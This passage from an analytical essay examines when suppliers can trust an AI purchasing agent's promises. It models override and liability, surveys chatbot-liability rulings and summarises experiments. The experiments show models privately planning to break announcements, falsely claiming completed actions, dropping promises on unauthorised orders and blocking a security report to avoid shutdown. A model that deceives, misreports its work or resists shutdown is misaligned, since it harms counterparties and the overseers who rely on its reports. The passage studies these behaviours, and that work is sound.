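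The supplier in the model has less complete insurance. A broken promise pays it an average of 48 instead of 80, which doesn't quite cover the tooling. If keeping the promise would cost the manufacturer 70, the manager would break it, and the promise would be worth 0.06 × 80 + 0.94 × 48 = 49.92. The supplier would narrowly refuse. With slightly better insurance, it would accept a promise that it expected the manufacturer to break.

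Generous damages have a drawback. Polinsky notes that the usual measure encourages people to spend too much in reliance on a contract, because they recover the value of performance even when the other party doesn't perform. A fully insured supplier would have no reason to check whether the agent was reliable before installing the tooling, so its willingness to do business would be weak evidence that it believed the promise.

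### Where the result breaks

The table assumes fairly good courts and a manager who almost always decides. Changing either assumption shows how far the result depends on it.

| Chance of enforcement (*q*) | Chance a manager decides (*o*) | Worth of the promise | Expected cost of defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 69.76 (accepts) | 57.6 (yields) |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 72.32 (accepts) | 43.2 (resists) |
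| 0.3 | 0.9 | 21.72 (refuses) | 10.2 (resists) |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 77.76 (accepts) | 9.6 (resists) |

The manager keeps the promise only if 60*q* + 20 is more than 40, so *q*, the chance of enforcement, has to be above one third. Just below that point, the manager breaks the promise and its worth falls from about 78 to about 24. The promise is then worth less with an override than without one. If *q* is 0.3 and the agent acts alone, the promise is worth 55.2 and the supplier accepts it. Giving a manager a 90% chance of deciding reduces that worth to 21.72. When *q* is below one third, no value of *o* makes the supplier both accept the promise and resist the threat.

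Higher damages can make up for weak enforcement, but only within limits. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models what a provider of AI-produced work can credibly pledge to its clients, sets three conditions. The pledge must be at least the value at stake divided by the chance of proving failure, and it can't exceed either the capital the client can reach or the multiple of the value that courts will enforce. With the original numbers, a pledge to make the supplier whole would have to be 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. At a one-in-three chance of proving failure, it would have to be 240, three times what the order is worth, and a court might well refuse to enforce it. Smaller damages would be enough to make the manager keep the promise, just over 25 when *q* is 0.8 and just over 60 when it is one third.

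The threat depends more on *o*. With the original chance of enforcement, the supplier resists once a manager has at least a 31% chance of deciding, compared with 58% without liability. Liability therefore lets a firm protect its suppliers from threats with less supervision, but some is still needed.

The size of the threat matters too. Schelling showed that a threat succeeds only if the probability of its being carried out exceeds 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the target's loss if it defies the threat and the act follows, divided by its gain if it defies the threat and nothing happens. Both are measured against giving in. Compared with yielding, the supplier loses 150 if it defies the threat and is attacked, and saves 50 if it isn't attacked. *X* is therefore 3, and the threat needs a credibility above 0.25. If the supplier expects to recover 80 in damages, its loss falls to 70, which reduces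 *X* to 1.4 and raises the minimum credibility to about 0.42.

Override leaves the threat with a credibility of 0.06, far below either figure, but a 6% chance of much greater harm could still frighten the supplier. Without liability, a threat to do more than about 833 of harm would succeed. If the manufacturer is liable for half the harm, as it is in the model, the threat would have to exceed about 1,390. An agent can therefore make up for much of its lost credibility by threatening greater harm, provided it seems capable of causing it. The supplier should examine whether the agent could actually do that much damage.

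### What the supplier knows and when the manager acts

The promise switches between worthless and nearly certain as *q* crosses one third because the supplier in the model knows every number. A real supplier won't know exactly what keeping the promise will cost the manufacturer next year. Suppose it knows only that the cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100, and that the manager will learn the true figure before deciding. With the original damages, the manager keeps the promise 68% of the time. The promise's credibility is then 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.06 = 0.672, not much better than the agent's own 0.6. The promise is still worth about 69.5, so the supplier accepts it.

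With this uncertainty, the chance of enforcement must be above two thirds for override and liability together to make the promise more believable than it would be from the agent alone. The supplier will accept the promise if the chance is above about 41%, because damages make up for some of the lost credibility. Between those figures, it accepts a promise that it believes less than it would believe the agent alone. The supplier also has to know that it can sue, because if it wrongly thinks nobody is liable, it will expect the manager to cancel the order and will refuse a good promise.

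The model also assumes that the supplier can rely on the no-harm assurance. With neither override nor liability, a 35% chance that the manufacturer spreads the reports anyway would raise the expected cost of yielding to 50 + 0.35 × 200 = 120, the same as the cost of defiance.

Finally, the manager has to act in time, and *o* measures how often that happens, not whether the manager has the power to override. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it. If a manager approves whatever the purchasing agent proposes, *o* is likewise close to zero.

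The manufacturer has months to reconsider an order for next year's parts, but an agent can publish false reports in seconds. The manager might therefore have a 90% chance of deciding about the order and only a 20% chance of stopping the reports. The promise would still be worth 78.72, but defying the threat would cost 57.6, so the supplier would give in.

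## Finding out who must answer for the agent's promise

In the model, the promise to buy next year's parts was worth about $78,000 to the supplier when a court was likely to enforce it, and about $22,000 when a court probably wouldn't. A real supplier has to estimate the chance of enforcement, and for that it needs to know which company deployed the agent, whether the agent had authority to make the promise, whether a disclaimer cancels it, what a court would award and whether the company could pay. Courts have started to deal with these questions, but mostly in cases about false statements rather than broken promises.

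### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The website's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could still claim a reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that said the airline did not accept claims after travel.

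Moffatt bought full-fare tickets both ways and applied for the refund within a week of the first booking. After months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to pay, so its staff in effect overrode the chatbot's promise.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been odd even if the chatbot had counted as an agent, because companies routinely answer for what their human agents do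 on the job.

Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a business carelessly gave a customer false information and the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference he calculated between the full and bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

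The decision has had more attention than its legal weight would suggest. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, find its reasoning persuasive but point out that it doesn't bind South African courts and that no similar case has yet been reported there. A more serious limit for the supplier is that Moffatt won because the chatbot had misdescribed an existing policy, not because the airline had broken a promise. When the manufacturer's agent promises an order for next year, it says nothing false about the present if the manufacturer intends to place the order. If a manager later cancels it, the supplier will normally have to show that there was a contract. *Moffatt* is good evidence that a company is responsible for what its software says, but it is weaker evidence that those statements create a contract.

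### Who deployed the agent

Air Canada ran its own website, so nobody doubted which company the chatbot represented. This is less obvious when one company builds the software and another uses it. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, decided a case about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company run by two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. According to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, the chatbot told a visitor that both men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had completed the training.

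Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside contractor had built and trained it. The court still held the company liable, treating the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct because it had decisive influence over how the chatbot communicated. As evidence of that influence, the court cited how easily Aesthetify had the chatbot reprogrammed after a complaint. If other courts reason the same way, a principal that can override its agent will find it hard to deny responsibility for it, and the two conditions in the thesis will usually occur together.

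DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents *Moffatt* and the Hamm ruling as early signs that companies will be, in effect, strictly liable for what chatbots tell customers on their own websites. The firm had found no similar American decision as of June 2026. It also notes that neither case came from a high-level court, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may still reverse the Hamm ruling on appeal.

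On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich reached a similar conclusion about Google in LG München I (2026). The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above its search results. When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the overview answered "Yes" and connected the publisher to dubious companies. None of the web pages it cited made that connection.

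German courts have usually treated a search engine as an indirect contributor to other people's statements, liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because Google had introduced the AI and was the only one who could influence its algorithms. As PPC Land explains, the court also worried that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the cited websites had never made the false claims. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026).

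This ruling is about false statements, not promises, so it doesn't show that a supplier could enforce an order. It is more relevant to the manufacturer's threat. If an agent spread false reports about the supplier's parts, it would be doing roughly what Google's AI did to the publishers, and a court that followed the Munich reasoning would treat the reports as the manufacturer's own even if no manager had approved them. But the publishers won an injunction and no compensation, so the case gives little indication of how much the manufacturer would have to pay in damages for an attack.

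A recent US case put responsibility on the user. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued under laws against unauthorized access to computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court held in August that Amazon was unlikely to win, because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ballard Spahr (2026) adds that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", and that it relied partly on the way the system routed information through the user's own device. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating the site. According to ZwillGen, the court acknowledged "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents.

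The German and American judges may not disagree. They all treated the software as a tool and looked for whoever was using it. Aesthetify and Google themselves used AI to address the public, whereas Perplexity's users sent its assistant to do their shopping. On that reasoning, if a consumer's agent orders a washing machine, the consumer, not the developer, probably owes the shop the price. But the American court was interpreting computer-access laws at a preliminary stage, and a court hearing a contract claim might rule differently.

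A supplier can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking for the full legal name of the company that will appear as the buyer. It should confirm the answer with that company through a channel the agent doesn't control.

### Whether the agent had authority

The manufacturer deployed the agent, but a company doesn't have to keep every promise that someone makes in its name. With human agents, whether the company is bound depends on the agent's authority. Actual authority is permission that the principal has given the agent, either explicitly or by assigning a job that requires it. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission.

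Suppose the manufacturer privately limits its purchasing agent to orders of $50,000, and the agent places one for $80,000. The agent has no actual authority to place that order. But if the manufacturer introduced the agent to suppliers as its buyer and paid for several earlier orders of that size, it would probably have to honor this one too. A supplier that knew about the limit could not hold the manufacturer to the order on that basis.

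Apparent authority has to come from something the principal did, so an agent's own claim to have authority does very little to establish it. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a case that shows why. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user took this advice and sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

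The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that the AI could not make a binding promise of its own because it is not a legal person. It also held that the promise did not express the developer's intentions, since nothing showed that the developer had set up the chatbot to offer compensation. Sixth Tone reports that the developer had never authorized the system to speak for the company in this way. The court also thought the user could not reasonably have relied on such a promise, because AI-generated text is so unpredictable.

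Interpretations of how far this ruling extends differ. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, takes it to mean that AI cannot act as an agent or representative. The CTILS account attributes the result more narrowly to the specific circumstances of the case. Under the narrower reading, the supplier may still be able to hold the manufacturer to its agent's promise. The Hangzhou developer had built a chatbot to answer questions, and it produced a promise that nobody had asked it to make. The manufacturer, however, set up its agent to buy parts and intended it to make promises to buy them. The supplier should still be cautious if the agent offers something outside that job, such as a share in the manufacturer's profits.

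Lawyers disagree about whether rules of authority should apply to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, because only a person can be an agent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could treat some programs as agents without making them legal persons.

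Whether the law treats software as a tool or as an agent matters most when the software makes a promise that its principal never wanted. If it is only a tool, the principal has in effect made the promise and needs an excuse, such as that the supplier must have realized it was a mistake. If it is legally an agent, the principal can also argue that it exceeded its authority. The tool theory therefore tends to protect the supplier better. Under the agent theory, the supplier may also have no one to recover from, because a human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the other party himself, but software has no money to do so.

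The German cases suggest that the choice matters less when the principal clearly controls the system. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, interprets the Munich ruling as treating the AI's output as authorship. The Hamm court only compared Aesthetify's chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. The operator lost in both cases. Vetrugno concludes that any company that uses a generative system to deal with the public is now responsible for what the system says. The Hangzhou case suggests that this is too broad, at least outside Germany.

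### Whether a disclaimer helps the firm

A manufacturer may want its agent to negotiate freely while a notice at the bottom of each message says that nothing the agent writes is binding. Notices helped the developer in Hangzhou. The court found that the developer had taken reasonable care, partly because it had put warnings about AI-generated content on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface.

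The German courts were less receptive to the argument that users know AI makes mistakes. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The Munich court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have discovered the truth. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every one. Aesthetify made a similar argument, and the Hamm court said that many people trust computers more than they trust humans. It also doubted that the company would have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it.

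None of these decisions settles how a clear disclaimer would affect a promise. The Munich court noted that the overviews contained no warning that they could be unreliable. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers treated that defense as unproven. The Hamm court also left open whether a company must answer for statements that a user provokes with leading questions. A supplier that manipulates the agent into making an absurdly generous promise therefore cannot count on a court to enforce it.

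The supplier has reason to worry about a disclaimer even if it isn't sure a court would uphold it. In the model, a 50% chance that the court would uphold the disclaimer cuts the chance of enforcement from 0.8 to 0.4. The manager would still keep the promise, which would be worth $77,760. At 60%, the chance of enforcement falls to 0.32, so the manager would cancel the order and the promise would be worth only about $22,850.

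The disclaimer also hurts the manufacturer, because a supplier that takes it seriously won't pay for the tooling. If the disclaimer is fully effective and no reputation is at stake, the manufacturer faces no penalty for breaking the agent's promise. A manufacturer that wants suppliers to rely on its agent should be willing to sign an order stating that the disclaimer doesn't apply, so a refusal gives suppliers reason to doubt the promise.

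### What the supplier could recover

A supplier also needs to confirm that it has a contract before it spends money. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026) describes a car dealer that revoked its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. A business can generally withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so a customer's rights may depend on having accepted in time. The supplier should accept in writing and keep a record of the conversation. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which made the claim much easier to prove.

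The amount the supplier can recover depends on the kind of claim. A claim for breach of contract could bring the full $80,000 it expected from the order, whereas one for misrepresentation would usually bring only the $50,000 it spent on tooling. The manager in the model keeps the promise if the chance of enforcement is above 25% with the larger award, or above 40% with the smaller one. The distinction made little difference to Moffatt. Rivers aimed to undo the effects of the false statement, but he used the bereavement fare as his benchmark, so Moffatt received roughly what the chatbot had offered.

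Some remedies would not help the supplier. Aesthetify had to stop making the false claims and pay €260 toward the cost of a warning letter. An order like this protects future customers, but it does not compensate a supplier that has already bought useless tooling.

New AI liability laws mostly cover harm. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, applies when someone claims that an AI system harmed them, and it doesn't turn an agent's promise into a contract. As DLA Piper explains, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and who else was at fault.

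The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data caused by defective products. It does not cover purely financial losses, and companies cannot claim under it, so a supplier could not use it to recover an unpaid invoice. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, also addresses harm. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

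Government lawsuits have a similar focus. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI after 700 of its AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

Measures like these do more to weaken threats than to strengthen promises. In California, for example, a manufacturer whose agent spread false reports could no longer defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But to enforce the order, the supplier has to rely on older, more general law. The most useful American statute is probably the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted. Under the act, software acting for two parties can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms.

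### Whether the principal can pay

A supplier can have a strong claim against a company that has no money to pay it. For example, the manufacturer could set up a shell company, with few assets or activities of its own, to deploy the purchasing agent and sign the orders. If the shell broke its promise, the supplier could sue it, but the manufacturer generally wouldn't have to pay, because it would only be a shareholder. Courts make exceptions in cases such as fraud, but a supplier would be unwise to depend on one.

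A supplier may be unable to make a state body pay, even when that body has plenty of money. Many governments allow lawsuits over commercial contracts, but some public bodies keep immunity from certain claims, and a supplier that wins in court may still be unable to seize state property. London's lenders had this problem with the Stuart kings, whose concern for their reputation didn't make them pay on time.

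Sometimes the supplier can't find anyone to sue. An agent might operate from rented servers, pay in cryptocurrency and give the name of a company that doesn't exist. The owner may be rich, but if the supplier can't identify him, a court can't make him pay and his reputation won't suffer.

The table applies the model from the last section to these principals, with amounts in thousands of dollars. Keeping the promise still costs the principal 40, and the supplier still has to spend 50 on tooling to get an order worth 80. A manager or owner has a 90% chance of making the final decision, except in the last row, where nobody can interfere with the agent.

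| Who is behind the agent | Damages a court could collect | Reputation at stake | Chance the promise is good | Worth of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable manufacturer | 60 | 20 | 0.96 | 78.72 (accepts) |
| Shell company | 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 12.32 (refuses) |
| Immune state body that rarely buys | 0 | 20 | 0.06 | 4.8 (refuses) |
| Immune state body that needs its suppliers | 0 | 50 | 0.96 | 76.8 (accepts) |
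| Untraceable owner | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 4.8 (refuses) |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 48 (refuses) |

In the example of the manufacturer and the shell company, the supplier still has a 0.8 chance of winning in court, but the shell would need more than 50 in assets before its manager had reason to keep the promise. A supplier can check a company's public accounts, if it has any, and ask the parent to guarantee the order. If a profitable manufacturer insists on contracting through an empty subsidiary and refuses to guarantee its debts, the supplier should assume that the manufacturer wants to be able to break the promise.

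A judgment-proof shell also has much less reason to call off a threat. Spreading the false reports would cost it only 18, compared with 90 for the accountable manufacturer, because a court could take no more than the 10 the shell owns. If its owner uses the shell to bargain with many suppliers, a reputation for toughness could easily be worth more than 18.

In the last two rows, the supplier has no claim against anyone, yet the promise is worth ten times as much when the agent has no owner who can interfere. The supplier would still refuse, because the agent does what it said only 60% of the time and the supplier needs more than 62.5%. But an untraceable owner could easily pretend not to exist, and the supplier would have to judge the agent's reliability from its behavior alone.

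## Testing whether the agent itself keeps its word

If nobody supervises an agent, the supplier has to judge how often the agent will keep its word. The numerical model used an assumed rate of 60%. Researchers have started to measure the real rate, which varies greatly with the AI model and the situation.

An agent can break a promise in three ways. It may be able to keep the promise but do something more advantageous instead, which we can call unwillingness without implying anything about what the agent wants. It may have promised something it can't do, which is inability. Or it may be confused about who can release it from the promise, and break it because the wrong person said to.

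### Promises that nobody enforces

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games. In one game, every player starts with five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which grows by half before the players divide it equally. With three players, a token put into the pool returns only half a token to the player who gave it. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, although each would finish with 7.5 tokens instead of 5 if all three gave everything. Before choosing, the model reads every player's announcement, including its own. It faces no penalty for doing something other than what it announced.

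Models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Another model graded the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures. For most models, the reasoning usually either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the departure.

The 56.6% figure comes from announcements the researchers wrote so that every model would face the same temptations, so it isn't the chance that a purchasing agent won't pay. The prompt told each model what it had announced. A model that ignored this information would depart from its announcement half the time in the three games with two options, and five times in six in the three games with six options. The average is 66.7%, exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. Some of these models seem to have ignored the announcement entirely. Shi and colleagues argue that a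 model that breaks a promise assigned to it would probably break its own too, but their experiment couldn't test this.

Many of the departures also hurt nobody. In one game the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so a player that announced an effort of 5 can drop to 2 without hurting the group if someone else has announced 2. Models departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense, which is closer to taking the supplier's parts and not paying.

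The models in that average behaved very differently. In the three-player token game, GPT-5 gave less than it had announced essentially every time it had announced giving anything, while Qwen3-30B never did. But Qwen3-30B may just tend to repeat whatever number it has announced, rather than being more trustworthy, since it also passed up most of the harmless gains in the effort game.

The prompts also gave every model the goal to "maximize your final payout". A purchasing agent told only to minimize costs is in much the same position. The results are much less informative about an agent instructed to honor its agreements.

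### What changes when agents meet again

In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let three models write their own announcements and play the same six games for ten rounds, in groups of five. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then acted. After every round, it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. Those ratings went into its prompt for the next round.

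In groups made up of a single model, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the effort game to 98.6% for Llama-4-Maverick in a game about going to a crowded bar. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%. The supplier therefore learns little from knowing which model the manufacturer uses unless it also knows how that model behaves in a similar situation.

The clearest change came in a game where five diners split the bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order, but everyone scores 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. In the first round, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Claude agents broke 6% of their announcements in the second round and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% of theirs in every round.

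Claude's average score stayed close to 2.00 in every round, even though this looks like the effect of reputation. The Claude agents kept ordering the expensive dish but mostly started announcing it truthfully. A purchasing agent that changed in this way would stop misleading the supplier, but it wouldn't start paying. Llama, by contrast, broke 98.4% of its announcements by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and scored 2.99.

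The token game is better evidence that repeated dealings can improve conduct. Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 100% to 8%, and its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which means its average contribution rose from zero to about two tokens. GPT-5.2's rate also fell, from 97% to 5%, but its payoff ended at 5.03, which means it had become honest about its contributions while giving almost nothing.

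The experiment doesn't establish that reputation caused even Claude's improvement. It had no comparison group that played ten rounds without seeing the others' past behavior, and Shi and colleagues accept that the changes may reflect sensitivity to the prompt. The players also couldn't refuse to deal with an agent that had let them down, whereas a supplier can. And the agents had no principals, so the games didn't test the kind of reputation that matters in the numerical model, which belongs to the manufacturer and stays with it even after it replaces the agent.

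When one Llama agent played the dining game with four Claude agents and announced first, it averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The researchers attribute this to Llama responding to announcements as if they were commitments, whereas Claude and GPT-5.2 treated them as cheap talk. The gap remained after ten rounds. A supplier that lets its own agent negotiate should find out whether that agent also treats announcements as commitments.

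Where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in their private plans. This seems to conflict with the one-round study, where models rarely acknowledged the change. One likely reason is that the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The plans predicted the behavior, though they may not reveal what caused it. A manager who could read them would have foreseen most of these breaches, while a supplier would have seen only the announcement.

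### Promises the agent can't carry out

Most chatbots run only when someone writes to them. If one replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" without using a scheduling tool, no reminder will come. *Empty Commitments* tested this with 293 requests for actions such as reminders, callbacks and later deliveries. Four small open-weight models answered them in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had only tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one useful ability: scheduling, long-term memory or passing a task to human staff.

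With no tools and no information about their limits, the small models promised something they had no way of doing in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have done it already in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

The figure for the small models is probably somewhat too high. GPT-6.1 Sol graded all the replies, including its own, and human annotators disagreed with some of the failures it found. Without these false alarms, the failure rate would still be at least 31.5%. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests from templates. On requests adapted from a collection of voice-assistant commands, the failure rate was 26.2%.

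Giving the small models a scheduler reduced their failures to 14.8%, but they didn't always use it. Of the promises that required a tool, 7.6% came without any attempt to use one, even excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. Telling the models plainly what they could and couldn't do reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. With a scheduler, stricter instructions to schedule the task or say no helped slightly, but also made the models turn down more requests they could have carried out.

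A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by writing "I'll send the order on Monday" when it has no way to act on Monday. The supplier shouldn't take this as bad faith, but it shouldn't buy tooling until the order arrives.

### Who can release the agent

The person who receives a promise can normally release the speaker from it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tested whether agents follow this rule in 1,440 scripted workplace chats. In each, a team member asks the agent to do something once a condition is met, such as booking a room when the agenda is final, and the agent promises to do it. In most chats, someone later tries to cancel the request. This may be the person who made it, a colleague that person has put in charge of the decision, an uninvolved colleague, a manager or a bot.

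The six models made two opposite mistakes. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, still did what it had promised in 69% of runs after the person who had made the request cancelled it directly. In the transcripts, it acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few messages later. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never did this, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when an uninvolved colleague told them to, and in 97% and 100% when a manager did.

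Some models also dropped promises that nobody had cancelled. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 17% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in 64%, partly because one task left out information the agent needed.

The larger models sometimes dropped a promise without checking when someone who had no right to cancel the request tried to cancel it. Adding a paragraph of company policy about who may cancel a request largely fixed this, reducing GPT-6.1 Sol's error rate in these cases from 28% to 1%. The policy did little for small models that went ahead after a valid cancellation, but a running record of their promises helped.

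Everyone in these chats worked for the same company, but the supplier is outside the manufacturer. A manager may well be entitled to tell the purchasing agent not to place an order, but can't release the manufacturer from what it owes the supplier. An employee might also wrongly tell the agent that the supplier has agreed to cancel. When the models in the study were given a second-hand report like this and no policy to follow, four of the six checked with the person concerned in 10% of runs or fewer. The supplier could therefore lose the order without anyone at the manufacturer deciding to break the promise.

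### What a liable principal can cure

Liability helps most when an agent is unwilling to keep a promise, because a manager can step in and keep it. Suppose, as in the numerical model, that a liable manufacturer's manager makes the final decision 90% of the time. If the agent on its own would keep 20% of its promises, the manufacturer still keeps 92%. If the agent would keep 90%, the manufacturer keeps 99%. The agent's own reliability matters much more if the manager decides only 20% of the time, because the manufacturer then keeps 36% of its promises with the less reliable agent and 92% with the more reliable one.

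If no manager steps in, damages can still make the deal worthwhile for the supplier. With the model's figures, the supplier would pay for the tooling even if the agent kept only 7% of its promises. If nobody is liable either, the agent has to keep more than 62.5% for the supplier to go ahead, as before. Seven kept promises in a row would rule out a lower rate with 95% confidence, but only if they were as tempting to break as the one that matters and the manufacturer hasn't changed the AI model in the meantime. Paying promptly for seven small orders is weak evidence that an agent will place a large one when a competitor is cheaper.

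Sometimes an agent can't keep a promise because it lacks a scheduler or access to the ordering system. A liable principal can provide these and has a reason to pay for them, but it may not know about the promise. If a manufacturer's agent writes "I'll send the order on Monday" to a supplier and records nothing, no order appears for a manager to approve. The manufacturer may find out only when the supplier complains, and by then paying damages may be the only remedy left.

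The manufacturer can partly fix confusion about who can release the agent from a promise by writing a policy and choosing a model that follows it. It has more reason to do so if it must pay for orders the agent wrongly drops. But the manufacturer's liability won't deter an employee from telling the agent to forget an order unless managers pass the consequences on to that employee.

### The closest experiments so far

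No published experiment appears to have varied whether an agent's principal is liable and then measured whether the agent keeps its promises. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It put agents in simulated dilemmas where misconduct, such as blocking a security report to hide an attack, would help them complete a task or avoid being shut down. The agents ended in misconduct 70.3% of the time when the prompt didn't mention responsibility, 57.6% when it made the agent responsible for the outcome, and 76.9% when it made the user responsible.

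The rise complicates the thesis, because a responsible user is this experiment's closest match to an accountable principal. If promises work the same way, making the manufacturer liable would give its managers a reason to keep the agent's promises but make the agent itself slightly less reliable. The supplier would probably still gain overall if managers usually decide whether to keep those promises, but it could lose if managers rarely decide and it can't collect damages.

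A warning about responsibility can also have opposite effects on different models. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) warned an AI agent that it would be held responsible for tasks it passed to another agent. DeepSeek's model then passed on far fewer harmful tasks. With GPT-5 in both roles, the second agent fully carried out more harmful tasks after the warning.

Both experiments changed only the wording of a prompt, so nobody faced real consequences. Asking the agents about responsibility wouldn't settle the matter either. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about who was responsible for a decision had little to do with how they behaved.

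### An experiment on liability

A better test would use real money. One volunteer would play the supplier and another the manufacturer's manager, while an AI agent negotiated for the manufacturer. The agent would promise, in its own words, to place a future order if the supplier paid for tooling. The supplier would estimate the chance of getting the order and decide whether to pay. A cheaper competitor would then appear, and the agent would decide whether to place the promised order.

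The experiment would independently vary whether the manager could reverse the agent's decision and whether the manager would have to pay the supplier damages for a broken promise, with each rule applying in half of the negotiations. Everyone but the agent would always know the rules, and the agent would be told who pays damages in only half of the negotiations. This would separate the effect of liability on the agent from its effect on the manager. Further runs could keep the same rules but replace the principal, a named company with plenty of money, with a shell company that has almost none or an owner nobody could identify.

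In the main runs, the agent would have a working ordering tool, and nobody except the manager could interfere. A dropped order would then suggest that the agent was unwilling. Separate runs could test inability by removing the tool, or confusion by having a colleague tell the agent to cancel.

The researchers should record what the agent decided before the manager stepped in, whether the order finally went through, how likely the supplier thought that was, and whether the supplier paid for the tooling. The agent's decisions with neither override nor liability would give a measured rate to replace the model's 60%.

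The table shows the model's predicted share of promises kept, assuming that managers with an override decide 90% of the time and the agent behaves the same way in every condition.

| Condition | Agent alone keeps 20% | Agent alone keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No override, no liability | 20% | 90% |
| Liability only | 20% | 90% |
| Override only | 2% | 9% |
| Override and liability | 92% | 99% |

Real managers would probably keep more promises than the third row predicts, because many people dislike breaking their word even when there is no penalty. That would make the effect of liability smaller than the table suggests. The thesis would be doubtful if liable managers dropped orders about as often as managers who paid nothing, or if suppliers thought both kinds of promise were equally likely to be kept.

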